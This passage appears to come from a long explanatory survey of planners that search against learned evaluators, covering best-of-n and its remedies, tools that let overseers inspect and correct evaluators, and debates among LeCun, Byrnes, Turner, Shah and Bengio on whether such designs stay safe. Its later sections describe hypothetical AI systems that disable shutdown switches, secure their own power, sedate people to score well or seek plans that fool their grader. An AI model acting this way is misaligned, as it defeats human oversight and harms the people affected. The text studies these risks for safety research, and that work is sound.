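These remedies assume that best-of-n needs fixing. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does, even with the best possible n. A later paper, also co-written by Adam Block, replies that the answer depends on how success is measured.

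Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward. They make two assumptions about a given question:

- The reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the language model's ordinary answers.
- Some better policy exists that the language model *covers*. Coverage, C, is the average number of times more likely the better policy makes the answers it gives. If it always gives one answer that the language model writes 2% of the time, C is 50.

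As in Bakshi and Bose's limit, the possible loss grows with the square root of n, the number of answers drawn. Here it grows as ε√n, where ε is the evaluator's root-mean-square error. If one answer in 10,000 is overrated by 1 and the rest have no error, ε is only 0.01, but a search that draws 10,000 answers can lose 1. Drawing fewer answers limits this loss but makes good answers harder to find.

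In the worst case, no method can keep the loss below about a quarter of ε√C. Best-of-n can't always get close to that limit, because even with the best n, its loss can be as large as ε^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. When ε is 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001.

Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − cutoff) / β)

where β sets the degree of caution and the cutoff makes the average weight 1. These are the chi-squared weights that Bakshi and Bose later tried on robots. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. The system never returns an answer that scores below 0.8, and it makes the top answers ten times as likely as before. Drawing more answers doesn't change these weights, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. With the right β, the loss is within a constant factor of the best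 possible. But the right β depends on ε and C, which engineers usually don't know, and the method needs more draws than best-of-n, roughly 1/ε instead of 1/ε^(2/3).

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random one from the original model. They measure the reward model's error by the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. They argue that this suits reward models better than squared error does, because people usually supply comparisons rather than numerical scores. Multiplying every score by ten also changes the squared error, even though best-of-n would still choose the same answers.

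Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. The examples where it performed poorly relied on rare answers with very large differences in reward, but this measure counts every win equally, regardless of margin. Inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse on this measure.

Best-of-n still fails if n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M. This has the same form as a quantilizer. Its loss in win rate is at most a constant times

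(mismatch with the better policy at M) + M × (share of pairs misordered) + 1/N

The *mismatch* is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the original model's probability. Drawing more answers shrinks only the last term. The paper is purely theoretical, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice when n can be tuned.

The two results are compatible. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures of success agree, and a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal on both. The measures differ when some mistakes are much worse than others. A system whose answers are slightly better 99% of the time and disastrous 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%. That may be acceptable for choosing between drafts of a poem, but not for choosing a robot's route past a ditch. Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of misordered pairs can't guarantee a small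 loss in average reward.

The experiments favor pessimism less clearly than the theory does. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of pessimism held steady. Pessimism's peak accuracy was sometimes higher. But according to Sriraman and Block, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in those experiments, with either higher accuracy or fewer samples.

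### Choosing a remedy

Engineers who can check true quality on a few hundred examples should do that first, because they may find they need no remedy. If quality rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger, they can tune n or the temperature. If they can't check quality but know that ordinary proposals are rarely harmful, a quantilizer gives the clearest guarantee. Caution and Boney and colleagues' penalty are better suited to errors on unfamiliar options.

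The table compares the earlier example, in which quality collapses near the top, with a case in which the evaluator ranks every answer correctly. The four rules in the middle make no answer more than about ten times as likely as before, so they give the same protection against a rare disaster. The figures for soft best-of-n, pessimism and the quantilizer assume many draws.

| Rule | Average quality, evaluator right | Average quality, evaluator wrong near the top |
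|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Soft best-of-n, temperature 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pessimism, cutoff 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The quantilizer has the highest average score of any rule with this cap because it gives the top tenth of answers as much weight as the cap allows and gives the rest none. But if the evaluator were wrong about the whole top tenth and those answers were all worthless, the quantilizer would average 0, while best-of-10 would still average 0.29 because it sometimes draws none of them.

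The loss from caution looks small here because quality is spread evenly. If quality followed a bell curve and the evaluator were right, a random choice from the top 10% would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for best-of-1,000. The loss is greatest when good answers are very rare. Suppose only one answer in 10,000 solves a problem and the evaluator always identifies it. Best-of-10,000 would return a solution 63% of the time, but the quantilizer would do so at most 0.1% of the time.

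The other remedies have different drawbacks. An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computing as a single model to score each answer. Caution adds roughly one more scoring pass, and it can reject a correct answer for taking an unusual approach. A familiarity penalty can similarly keep a robot from using a good route that no driver has tried.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to reduce these drawbacks by adjusting how cautious their method is for each question. If many answers score close to the maximum, the method moves towards the weights that Huang and colleagues use, and if high scores are rare, it moves towards soft best-of-n. (They call the first case a heavy tail, which differs from the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.) They tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three language models, four reward models and up to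 1,024 answers. Accuracy stopped improving early with pessimism and eventually fell with best-of-n. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than pessimism and avoided the decline.

However, the method uses only the scores, and Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the scores was not a useful warning sign of exploitation. The method's estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 answers. Engineers would still need to check some of the chosen answers, as they would for the ranking test behind Bakshi and Bose's calibrated rule.

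None of these remedies corrects the evaluator. If it overrates a common kind of answer, the planner will still choose that kind often with a smaller n, the members of an ensemble will probably all overrate it, and a familiarity penalty won't lower its score. Engineers then need new labels on the options the planner chooses, or a fixed rule outside the score that excludes the bad ones.

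## What an overseer can inspect, change and stop

Engineers can relabel an option or write a rule against it only after someone notices that the evaluator overrates it. A planner's record of its options, predictions and scores can help only if people can find the mistake in it.

### Comparing the chosen plan with a rejected one

A cost map is the easiest evaluator to inspect. An operator can lay it over an aerial photo and see that a marsh has the same low value as a lawn. The route totals alone are much less helpful. They show why a delivery robot chose the marsh over the gravel, but the operator has to know that the green patch is wet to recognize that the marsh's estimate was far too low.

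It helps to work out what would have to change for the planner to choose the other route. *Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) describes fast ways to calculate such changes. In its user study, people found these explanations more satisfactory than explanations based on costs, and understood the problems better. In the earlier choice between tall grass and a detour, the explanation might be that the robot would go straight if the cost of tall grass fell from 1.9 per cell to below 1.8. An operator who knows the ground can judge that one figure without studying the rest of the map. *Why did my robot choose this path?* applies the same idea to off-road robots.

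In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan tested whether people can tell when a robot has the wrong priorities. Each of 99 participants received a list of prices, such as a dollar per second of travel, and judged whether a robot's route through a building was the best one at those prices. The robot weighed travel time, expected collisions and intrusion into private areas, and in half the scenarios its weights did not match the participant's prices. Everyone saw the route and its estimated results. About half also saw up to three rejected routes and what the robot would have gained and lost by taking each.

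The rejected routes multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. For a typical person and question, the fitted model gives these chances of being right:

| | Robot shares the person's priorities | Robot has other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen route only | 68% | 44% |
| Chosen and rejected routes | 89% | 75% |

Without seeing the robot's rejected routes, people did worse than chance when its priorities were wrong, and they were just as confident as when its priorities were right. This is good evidence for showing alternatives, but the robot's estimates of time and collisions were correct by design, so participants only had to spot wrong priorities. A learned evaluator can also get the estimates wrong, which makes the comparison with a rejected route wrong too.

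In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), Jose, Madsen and colleagues tried a similar display with four experienced ship's officers. A planner proposed a change of course to avoid other vessels, and the officer could accept it or take over. The planner's hand-written cost function had seven terms. The display showed an alternative course and named the term on which the proposed course had the largest advantage, such as how far apart the ships would pass.

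The officers rated the comparisons useful for understanding the planner but also reported more work. No group worked without the comparisons, so it remained unclear whether they helped the officers decide. The display also left out what would be lost by taking the proposed course, which could make a poor plan look good.

In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers rejected the planner's proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and then take a course that broke a collision-avoidance rule. The cost function had no term for communication, so a better explanation of the score would not have settled the disagreement.

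### What a single score hides

A learned value gives an overseer less to inspect than a map does. A value of 40, for example, would look the same whether the system expected to earn that reward by finishing its task or by disabling the camera that monitors it, so an overseer can learn almost nothing about a plan from its value alone.

One remedy is to keep the parts of the reward separate. Many rewards are sums, such as progress minus jolts minus damage. The system can learn a value for each part and add them up only when it compares options:

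Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w_mQ_m(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the expected future total of part i after taking action a in situation s, and wᵢ is the weight of that part. If the estimates are accurate, the choices stay the same, but an overseer can see which parts a high score comes from.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) built this into a standard learning algorithm and tested it on eight simulated control tasks. The simplest version performed clearly worse than the undivided algorithm. After two corrections to the training, the divided version did about as well, so the extra information need not reduce performance.

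Predicting each part of the reward separately exposed faults that a single total would have hidden. In a spacecraft-landing task, the predicted reward for landing was wrong near the end of each run. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations did not change during that time. Adding a timer to the observations improved the prediction. The predicted penalty for crashing was sometimes positive, which is impossible for a penalty.

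The largest part of a score isn't always the one that decides. Suppose a robot compares two routes:

| | Battery | Time | Jolts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | −50 | −4 | −3 | −57 |
| Route B | −50 | −6 | −2 | −58 |

Battery use makes up most of both totals but doesn't affect the choice. The time column determines it, because without that column the robot would choose B. MacGlashan and colleagues measure this *influence* for continuous actions such as steering by removing one part and checking how much the direction of the best small adjustment changes. When a simulated two-legged robot was about to fall into a pit, the penalty for falling briefly had more influence than forward progress did.

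*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people understand an agent better when they can see its expected rewards separately. In the study, 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for six kinds of expected reward, some saw maps of what the agent's network was sensitive to, some saw both, and some saw neither. People who saw the bars gave better descriptions of how the agent worked. The agent mistakenly expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight people noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

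But that is only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars. The displays also didn't reliably help people predict the agent's next move. On three of the 14 decisions, the group that saw everything made the worst predictions and the group that saw neither display made the best. Some participants complained that there was too much to take in.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that separate rewards helped people identify what agents preferred in a driving task and in Pacman. Such results are hard to compare because each study measures understanding in its own way. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found that there was no comprehensive way to assess it.

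A reward model for a chatbot usually learns from comparisons of whole answers, so its score isn't broken down into parts. Researchers can still test it on many inputs. In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models built for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently, and common words tended to score too high. In 2026 they found that reward models kept different value preferences depending on which language model they were built from, so the comparisons used in training don't account for everything a reward model prefers. Testing every one-token answer is easy, but it reveals little about how the model will judge a long argument or a computer program.

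### Testing a planner's predictions against rules

A search tree contains every predicted situation and score behind a decision, but it may have thousands of branches. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) warns that trees this large can overwhelm even experts. In *Beyond Value* (2022), Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues therefore let people write rules that the predictions should never break, and used a program to search the tree for violations.

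One agent played a strategy game using a learned world model and a learned estimate of its chance of winning. It won 80–90% of its games against various opponents, but the win rate didn't show how often its predictions were impossible. The developers examined one game that it lost, in which the search had predicted 103,520 changes from one game state to the next. In 26,540 of those predictions, an enemy base regained health, which the game doesn't allow. In 6,311, a base lost health although there were no troops to attack it.

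Seven graduate students who had studied reinforcement learning then tried the method for up to two hours each. They wrote 126 rules, of which 98 were correct, 12 were usually true, and 16 were wrong. People new to the agent can therefore write useful tests for it. The study didn't measure which rule violations led to bad moves or whether fixing them made the agent play better.

The method also requires a world model that predicts things people have names for, such as troops and buildings. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict lists of learned features instead. If no number in the list stands for health, an overseer can't write a rule that a base never gains health. Engineers can train another network to read such facts from the features, but that network may also be wrong.

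### Replacing or editing the evaluator

Engineers can often change an evaluator without retraining the rest of the system. For example, *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) introduces two ways to rank candidate paths in the software that steers NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. One calculates the steepness of the ground, and the other uses a trained network. Either can run before the rover's existing safety check.

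Xu and colleagues' tree searches for language models also ran with a different evaluator and no other change, but accuracy fell sharply. The evaluator was easy to replace, but only a test of the whole system could show that the replacement wasn't good.

Small edits are simplest when the evaluator scores only the present situation, as a cost map does. If an overseer raises the penalty on a street, the change takes effect the next time the robot plans. A learned value is harder to edit because it depends on what the system will do later.

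Suppose a robot is choosing between a crossroads and a bridge, and its planner looks no further ahead than either. From the crossroads, the robot currently drives past a school, which carries a penalty of 10 for time and 3 for disturbance. Going round the school would carry a penalty of 14, and the bridge route carries 16. The robot therefore chooses the crossroads, which has a stored value of 13. The town then asks the operator to triple the weight on disturbance. This raises the stored value for the crossroads to 10 + 9 = 19, so the robot takes the bridge. The best route is now through the crossroads and round the school, at 14, but the robot doesn't take it because the stored value is still based on driving past the school.

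MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The separate values describe the system's current behaviour, not how it will behave after adapting to new weights. Even so, they let an operator change the score immediately, while a single learned value would reflect the old reward until more training corrected it. A planner that searches far enough ahead to find the route round the school would also avoid the mistake.

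The evidence for easy replacement and editing comes from experiments on the systems themselves. These experiments didn't test whether an operator who sees bad behaviour can work out which weight to change and by how much.

### Checks that a high score can't override

A fixed check can reject an option no matter how well it scores. NASA's Mars rover Perseverance has relied on such a check for most of its driving. Its navigation program, ENav, ranks possible paths by travel time and roughness, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026). ENav then runs a slower check, called ACE, on only the top few paths. ACE estimates whether the rover's body and wheels will clear the ground. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* quotes Hiro Ono, who led a paper on ENav, as saying that more than 90% of the rover's journey had relied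 on autonomous driving.

ENav ranks paths by hand-written rules. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) added a network that predicts which ground ACE will reject, and kept ACE as the final check. The network's predictions matched ACE's results about 95% of the time on new terrain. If the network ranks a path highly and ACE rejects it, the rover loses time while the planner tries the next path. If the network ranks a good path too low, the rover may take a worse route or run out of time before finding any.

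In simulations on difficult ground, the learned ranking cut the average number of checks per decision from 216 to 90 when the planner stopped at the first safe path. The rover reached its goal in 69% of runs, about as often as before, and none of the failures came from breaking a safety limit. On terrain rebuilt from two real drives, the number of checks fell about sevenfold on one and tenfold on the other. Part of that larger drop probably came from the stopping rule, because ENav normally makes at least 275 checks even when it finds a safe path early. MLNav has been tested only in simulation, while the system with a record on Mars pairs the fixed check with a hand-written ranking.

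In December 2025, NASA had Anthropic's Claude models choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover from orbital images and slope data, a job that people normally do. Before sending the resulting commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres two days later.

Fixed checks also help on the road, at least in simulation, where Mosaic's collision check cut its at-fault collisions by more than half. But a check covers only what its designers thought of, and it uses the same sensors as the planner. ACE uses a height map built from the rover's cameras, so an error in the map can make its result wrong. Trying more paths also makes the planner more likely to find an unsafe one that the check wrongly passes. Suppose the check wrongly passes one unsafe path in 1,000, independently of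 the others, and no path ahead is safe. A planner that tries ten paths has a 1% chance of finding one that passes. A planner that tries all 1,694 paths in MLNav's standard list has an 82% chance. A learned ranking could make this worse. If ACE wrongly accepts some kind of ground, a network trained to predict ACE's results will learn to accept it too, and may rank paths over that ground first.

The system also needs a safe fallback for when every option fails. A rover can stand still and wait for instructions, and Mosaic brakes, but a ship in a busy channel may have no equally simple choice.

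Checks on language are harder to write than checks on physical movement. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design in which one module works out which kinds of action are permitted, a second picks the most useful action among them, and a guard blocks anything else. They argue that separating the rules from the goals lets people see and dispute the rules, which isn't possible when a single network combines the two. Their main example is an AI therapist that has to keep confidences but act when a patient is in danger. They don't measure whether the design improves oversight. The guard also has to decide whether a sentence counts as assessing the risk of self-harm, for example, which is much harder to judge than whether a wheel will hit a rock.

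### Preferences outside the evaluator

An overseer who has read and corrected the evaluator may still have missed other things that drive the system, such as which options the evaluator gets to score. A tree search like AlphaZero's may never visit a move to which the policy gives a very low probability. Best-of-n has the same limitation. If one in 1,000 of a language model's answers is the kind that a corrected reward model prefers, best-of-16 will have one to choose from only 1.6% of the time. Otherwise, the system will return the best of the model's usual answers.

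A proposal network trained on an old objective will also keep proposing what used to score well. The planner can reject these proposals by scoring them with the new evaluator, but this limits the harm only if the list also contains a better option and the system never acts on a proposal without scoring it.

A world model can encode preferences by leaving details out. Suppose a garden robot's world model learned to predict only what mattered for its first job, avoiding obstacles. It may treat flower beds and lawn as the same flat ground. An operator who now wants to protect the flowers can't do it by editing the evaluator, because the world model's predictions don't distinguish flower beds from lawn. Training the world model and evaluator together makes such omissions more likely. In TD-MPC2, for example, the old reward can influence which features the world model learns.

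Clear boundaries between components make a system easier to inspect and repair, but joint training often makes it perform better, as it did for the policy in Fu and colleagues' robot model. Even separate training doesn't guarantee independence. Crusher's learned costs suited the planner that the team used in training, so reading them as a plain description of the ground would have been a mistake.

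### Search inside a network

Like the hand-written planner, the learned network may look ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which picks a move in one pass without outside search. They chose positions with one clearly best line of play. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the squares of those later moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move, so the network was using this information.

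Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in 2025 in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no world model or planner, and it learned only from rewards. Its network still formed internal plans for where to push the boxes. When the researchers altered those plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

Both studies looked at networks that choose actions. Leela's network also estimates who will win, and the two outputs share most of their layers, so its evaluator could well use some of the same look-ahead. Neither study shows that a reward model or a robot's value function looks ahead internally. If one did, the recorded search tree would omit that part of the planning, and reducing the outer search to a single step would not remove it.

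## Whether the separation would keep a highly capable system safe

Engineers can correct a robot's evaluator because they can see the robot fail and stop it. If a system plans better than its overseers, its first serious mistake could be hard to notice or undo. LeCun argues that a planner with an explicit objective would still be safe. The AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner expect a capable planner to exploit such an objective. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful predictor with no goals instead.

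### LeCun's architecture

LeCun has favoured this kind of design for years. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, describes an agent that acts to optimize an objective, with some parts of the objective hardwired and others trainable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) divides the system into six modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task |
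| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from sensor data |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of actions |
| Cost | Combines a fixed *intrinsic cost* with a trainable *critic* |
| Actor | Proposes action sequences and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores current and predicted states with their costs |

The intrinsic cost measures immediate trouble, such as damage to the robot or a broken rule. Engineers write it, and training can't change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so it serves as a learned terminal value.

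The system plans by model-predictive control at several levels of detail. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) gives the example of a trip from a New York office to Paris. The upper level minimizes the distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of getting to the airport. The lower level minimizes the distance to the airport with a plan to go down to the street and take a taxi.

These slides, from a lecture in April 2026, also place guardrail costs along the predicted path and a task cost at its end. For a plan of H steps, the planner minimizes

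T(s_H) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_H)

where each s is a predicted state, T is the task cost and G is the sum of the guardrail costs.

LeCun (2024) says that such systems should be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he adds that language models rely on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes harmful answers less likely, but an unusual prompt may still produce one. A planner outputs only actions that its search has selected, so if the guardrails penalize every harmful result heavily enough, the planner will choose a different action. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, makes the same promise in *Real World. Real Intelligence*, which describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

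Current systems support part of the argument for safety. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC robot arms pursued whatever goal image people gave them, but those experiments had no guardrails to test.

A guardrail can also check only what the world model predicts. LeCun's slides present DINO-WM as an example of planning with a world model. A guardrail that checked DINO-WM's predictions would probably have approved the failing plans that Tian and colleagues found on the Wall task, because nearly all the predicted endings looked ordinary.

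### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead. Almost any goal therefore gives a capable planner a reason to avoid being switched off, a tendency known as *instrumental convergence*. In an earlier Facebook debate, which Parlons Futur reposted, Bengio asked LeCun to respond to this argument. LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. He added that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.

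How well a safeguard term works depends on its size. Suppose failing to deliver the coffee costs 10, and the operator switches the robot off on 10% of trips. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected cost is 1, so it will disable the switch unless the guardrail cost for doing so is above 1. If failure costs 1,000, the guardrail cost has to be above 100. A rule that rejects every plan to disable the switch would avoid this trade-off, and LeCun's slides call the guardrails "safety constraints" as well as costs. But the rule would have to cover every way of preventing a shutdown, including locking the operator out or persuading the operator to go home.

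LeCun's point about the delivered coffee applies only to tasks that end. Meta AI describes the agent's ultimate goal as minimizing the intrinsic cost over the long run, and that goal remains after the coffee has arrived.

### What to write in the intrinsic cost

Byrnes accepts that an architecture like LeCun's could be safe if someone knew what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, suggests terms for pain, hunger, curiosity and social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain, but gives no code for any of them.

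In Byrnes's view, the terms for pain, hunger and curiosity work against human control. If a robot is built to avoid a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Engineers could leave those terms out, but the system may need curiosity to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive. Treating the robot well wouldn't be enough either, because people who are treated well usually behave well in return partly out of other motives, such as kindness, which engineers would also have to build in.

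The social drives are harder to write. In one method Byrnes imagines, workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each scene from 1 to 10 on whether people nearby are happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. A robot that strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin might get excellent ratings, because the people would be happy, free of pain and praising the robot.

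Byrnes identifies two ways this could go wrong. The frozen network may misjudge scenes unlike those the workers rated, and the critic may wrongly predict the frozen network's output for a new plan. The planner makes both errors worse by searching for plans with a low predicted cost.

An invented example of a household robot shows why they need different remedies:

| Plan | True cost | Intrinsic cost | Critic's prediction |
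|---|---|---|---|
| Do the housework | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep everyone sedated and smiling | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Rewire the house to save time | 50 | 50 | 5 |

The robot starts by rewiring the house, because the critic predicts a cost of only 5. The intrinsic cost is 50, so the critic learns to predict a higher cost. The robot then sedates everyone, at a predicted cost of 6. The intrinsic cost is also 6, so experience confirms the prediction and the robot carries on. More experience can correct errors in the critic, provided everyone survives them, but not errors in the intrinsic cost.

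The position paper rules out changes to the intrinsic cost, whether through learning or from outside. This keeps the system from drifting or rewriting its own objective, but it also prevents people from correcting the designers' mistakes.

### Replies to Byrnes

One reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost would take its input from the world model's features rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network more reliable but thought labelling could become harder. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on whether the features currently represent the person's physical state or their distress. The features also change as the world model learns, so a fixed formula that penalized a "person in pain" feature would penalize something else if that feature came to represent "person lying down".

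Another reader suggested training a network on large amounts of text and video to predict how a typical person would feel. Byrnes replied that he had already assumed the best available training methods. These would improve the network, but the planner would still search for the network's mistakes.

Engineers could also penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to stop a system from learning or inventing anything new. Boney and colleagues' familiarity penalty had a similar effect on their running robot.

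Experiments in small systems support Byrnes's claim that planners find errors in a fixed evaluator, but they don't show that a good intrinsic cost is impossible to write. Byrnes thinks one probably exists, because people have built-in drives and are sometimes kind. He guesses those drives would fit in a few thousand lines of code at most, but nobody knows what that code would be.

### Turner's argument against aiming at evaluations

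Suppose engineers want an AI system to make diamonds. They train an actor to propose plans and a grader to estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce. Turner argued in 2022 that if this works as intended, the actor's goal is to get high estimates, so it has no reason to prefer a plan that would make diamonds over one that the grader wrongly estimates would make just as many.

Turner doesn't think a better grader would fix this. He imagines two people who love diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But a superintelligent system that cared only about the grader's estimates would look for whatever produced the highest estimate, which probably wouldn't be diamonds. It could do this without tampering with the grader's hardware. If the grade were what Albert Einstein would say about a plan after long thought, the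 system would look for a plan that misled the imaginary Einstein.

The number of possible plans makes this worse. If a plan has 20 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A grader that badly overrated only one in a billion billion would still overrate about 100 of them. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

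His alternative is a system that values diamonds directly. He illustrates the difference with two schoolchildren. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so fooling her would serve him as well as working. The other values hard work itself. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts he will be distracted later and finds an excuse to leave. He compares options, but he isn't looking for the one he would rate highest.

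Turner would produce such a system by rewarding it during training when it actually obtains diamonds. He expects it to develop many separate habits of thought that favour diamonds in different situations. It could still make mistakes, but it would have a reason to avoid plans that exploit its own errors, because those plans would leave it with fewer diamonds.

Turner calls a system a grader-optimizer when a high grade is the main or only thing it pursues. Someone who chooses the most enjoyable of five plans for an afternoon doesn't meet that definition. A planner that runs CEM on an evaluator's score has the structure he describes, although today's planners search far too narrowly to find most of the plans that worry him.

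### Objections to Turner

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that considering only a few plans doesn't make a system safe, because something had to generate those plans. If a network trained on a flawed reward proposes three plans, all three may exploit the flaw.

Shah also argued that direct values can go wrong in much the same way as graders. If engineers mistakenly reward a system for putting a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, it may come to value pictures. A child whose mother wanted him to value hard work might instead come to value difficulty, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fell.

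Even a system that values real diamonds will face borderline cases. Shah imagined one that finds it can save energy by allowing some impurities. It has to decide whether the results still count as diamonds, and with enough factories, even a tiny saving gives it a strong reason to decide that they do. Byrnes made the related point that the programmer may see a plan as exploiting a flaw in the system's idea of a diamond, while the system sees it as a clever way to make more diamonds.

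Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. A system with many habits that favour diamonds could lose one and still make diamonds, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest-graded plan. Shah answered that he was worried about wrong habits rather than missing ones, since a system that valued pictures, for example, would pursue them with all its intelligence.

He also thought graders could be stronger than Turner assumed. A grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan, reject plans that would make the actor much smarter than the grader, and approve plans to improve the grader first. It would only have to judge correctly the plans the actor could find, not every possible plan.

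Other participants doubted that developers would give up planning. Wei Dai argued that a system that searched for the best plan would outcompete one that didn't. Turner thought the opposite more likely, since a system that searches every plan has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Dai replied that people consider few plans and still talk themselves into dangerous ideologies.

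Another participant suggested that real planners would avoid the problem by choosing plans at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/temperature), the weighting MPPI uses. That helps when scores are close. But if refusing to shut down scores 100 and complying scores 0, a planner with a temperature of 10 refuses 99.995% of the time.

In experiments on today's systems, hard search led Bakshi and Bose's robot arm to plans that its evaluator overrated, as Turner would expect. But training a policy didn't remove the problem. Luo and colleagues' robot learned to open the wrong drawer more often because its evaluator couldn't tell the drawers apart. This is much like rewarding a system for pictures of diamonds. Neither experiment tested a system that could recognize errors in its own values and try to avoid them, so Turner's main claim for his alternative remains untested.

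### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio would separate prediction from action more completely than LeCun. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero aims to build an honest AI, called Scientist AI, that can act as a guardrail for other systems. The model estimates how likely statements are to be true and doesn't try to bring anything about. Before another system acts, the model would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

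LeCun's world model also learns only to predict. LeCun combines it with a cost function and a planner that searches for the plan with the lowest cost, whereas Bengio wants to use the predictor to answer questions and check other systems' plans.

The difference shrinks if someone automates the questions. A program could use the predictor to score 1,000 plans, then carry out the one with the highest score. That would be best-of-1,000 with the predictor as the evaluator, and it would favour plans whose success the predictor overestimates. Similarly, if the predictor is a guardrail and engineers train the acting system to propose plans that pass, training will also favour dangerous plans that the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

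A predictor without goals would at least have no motive to help a dangerous plan get approved, but whether it stays without goals depends on its training. Suppose engineers publish its forecasts about banks and reward it for accurate ones. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting customers to withdraw their money, so the training would reward the predictor for influencing events as well as for understanding them. Scoring it only on events that its forecasts can't affect would remove that incentive.

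Experiments haven't settled whether a highly capable predictor would stay free of goals. Researchers have found internal planning in networks that play chess and Sokoban, but those networks had learned to choose actions, so the findings are weak evidence about a network that learns only to predict.

### Finding the search inside a trained network

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 that people might not have to build the separation. If a trained network contains a general search process that can pursue different targets, engineers could find it and change its target. This is known as *retargeting the search*.

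Suppose a network has learned to run a company for profit. It might contain a search process that takes a target, such as higher profit, and works out how to reach it. The network will also have learned many concepts, perhaps including what its user wants. Engineers would locate the search process and that concept, then make the concept the search's target. They wouldn't have to write a definition of what the user wants, which is the part of LeCun's design that Byrnes considers unsolved.

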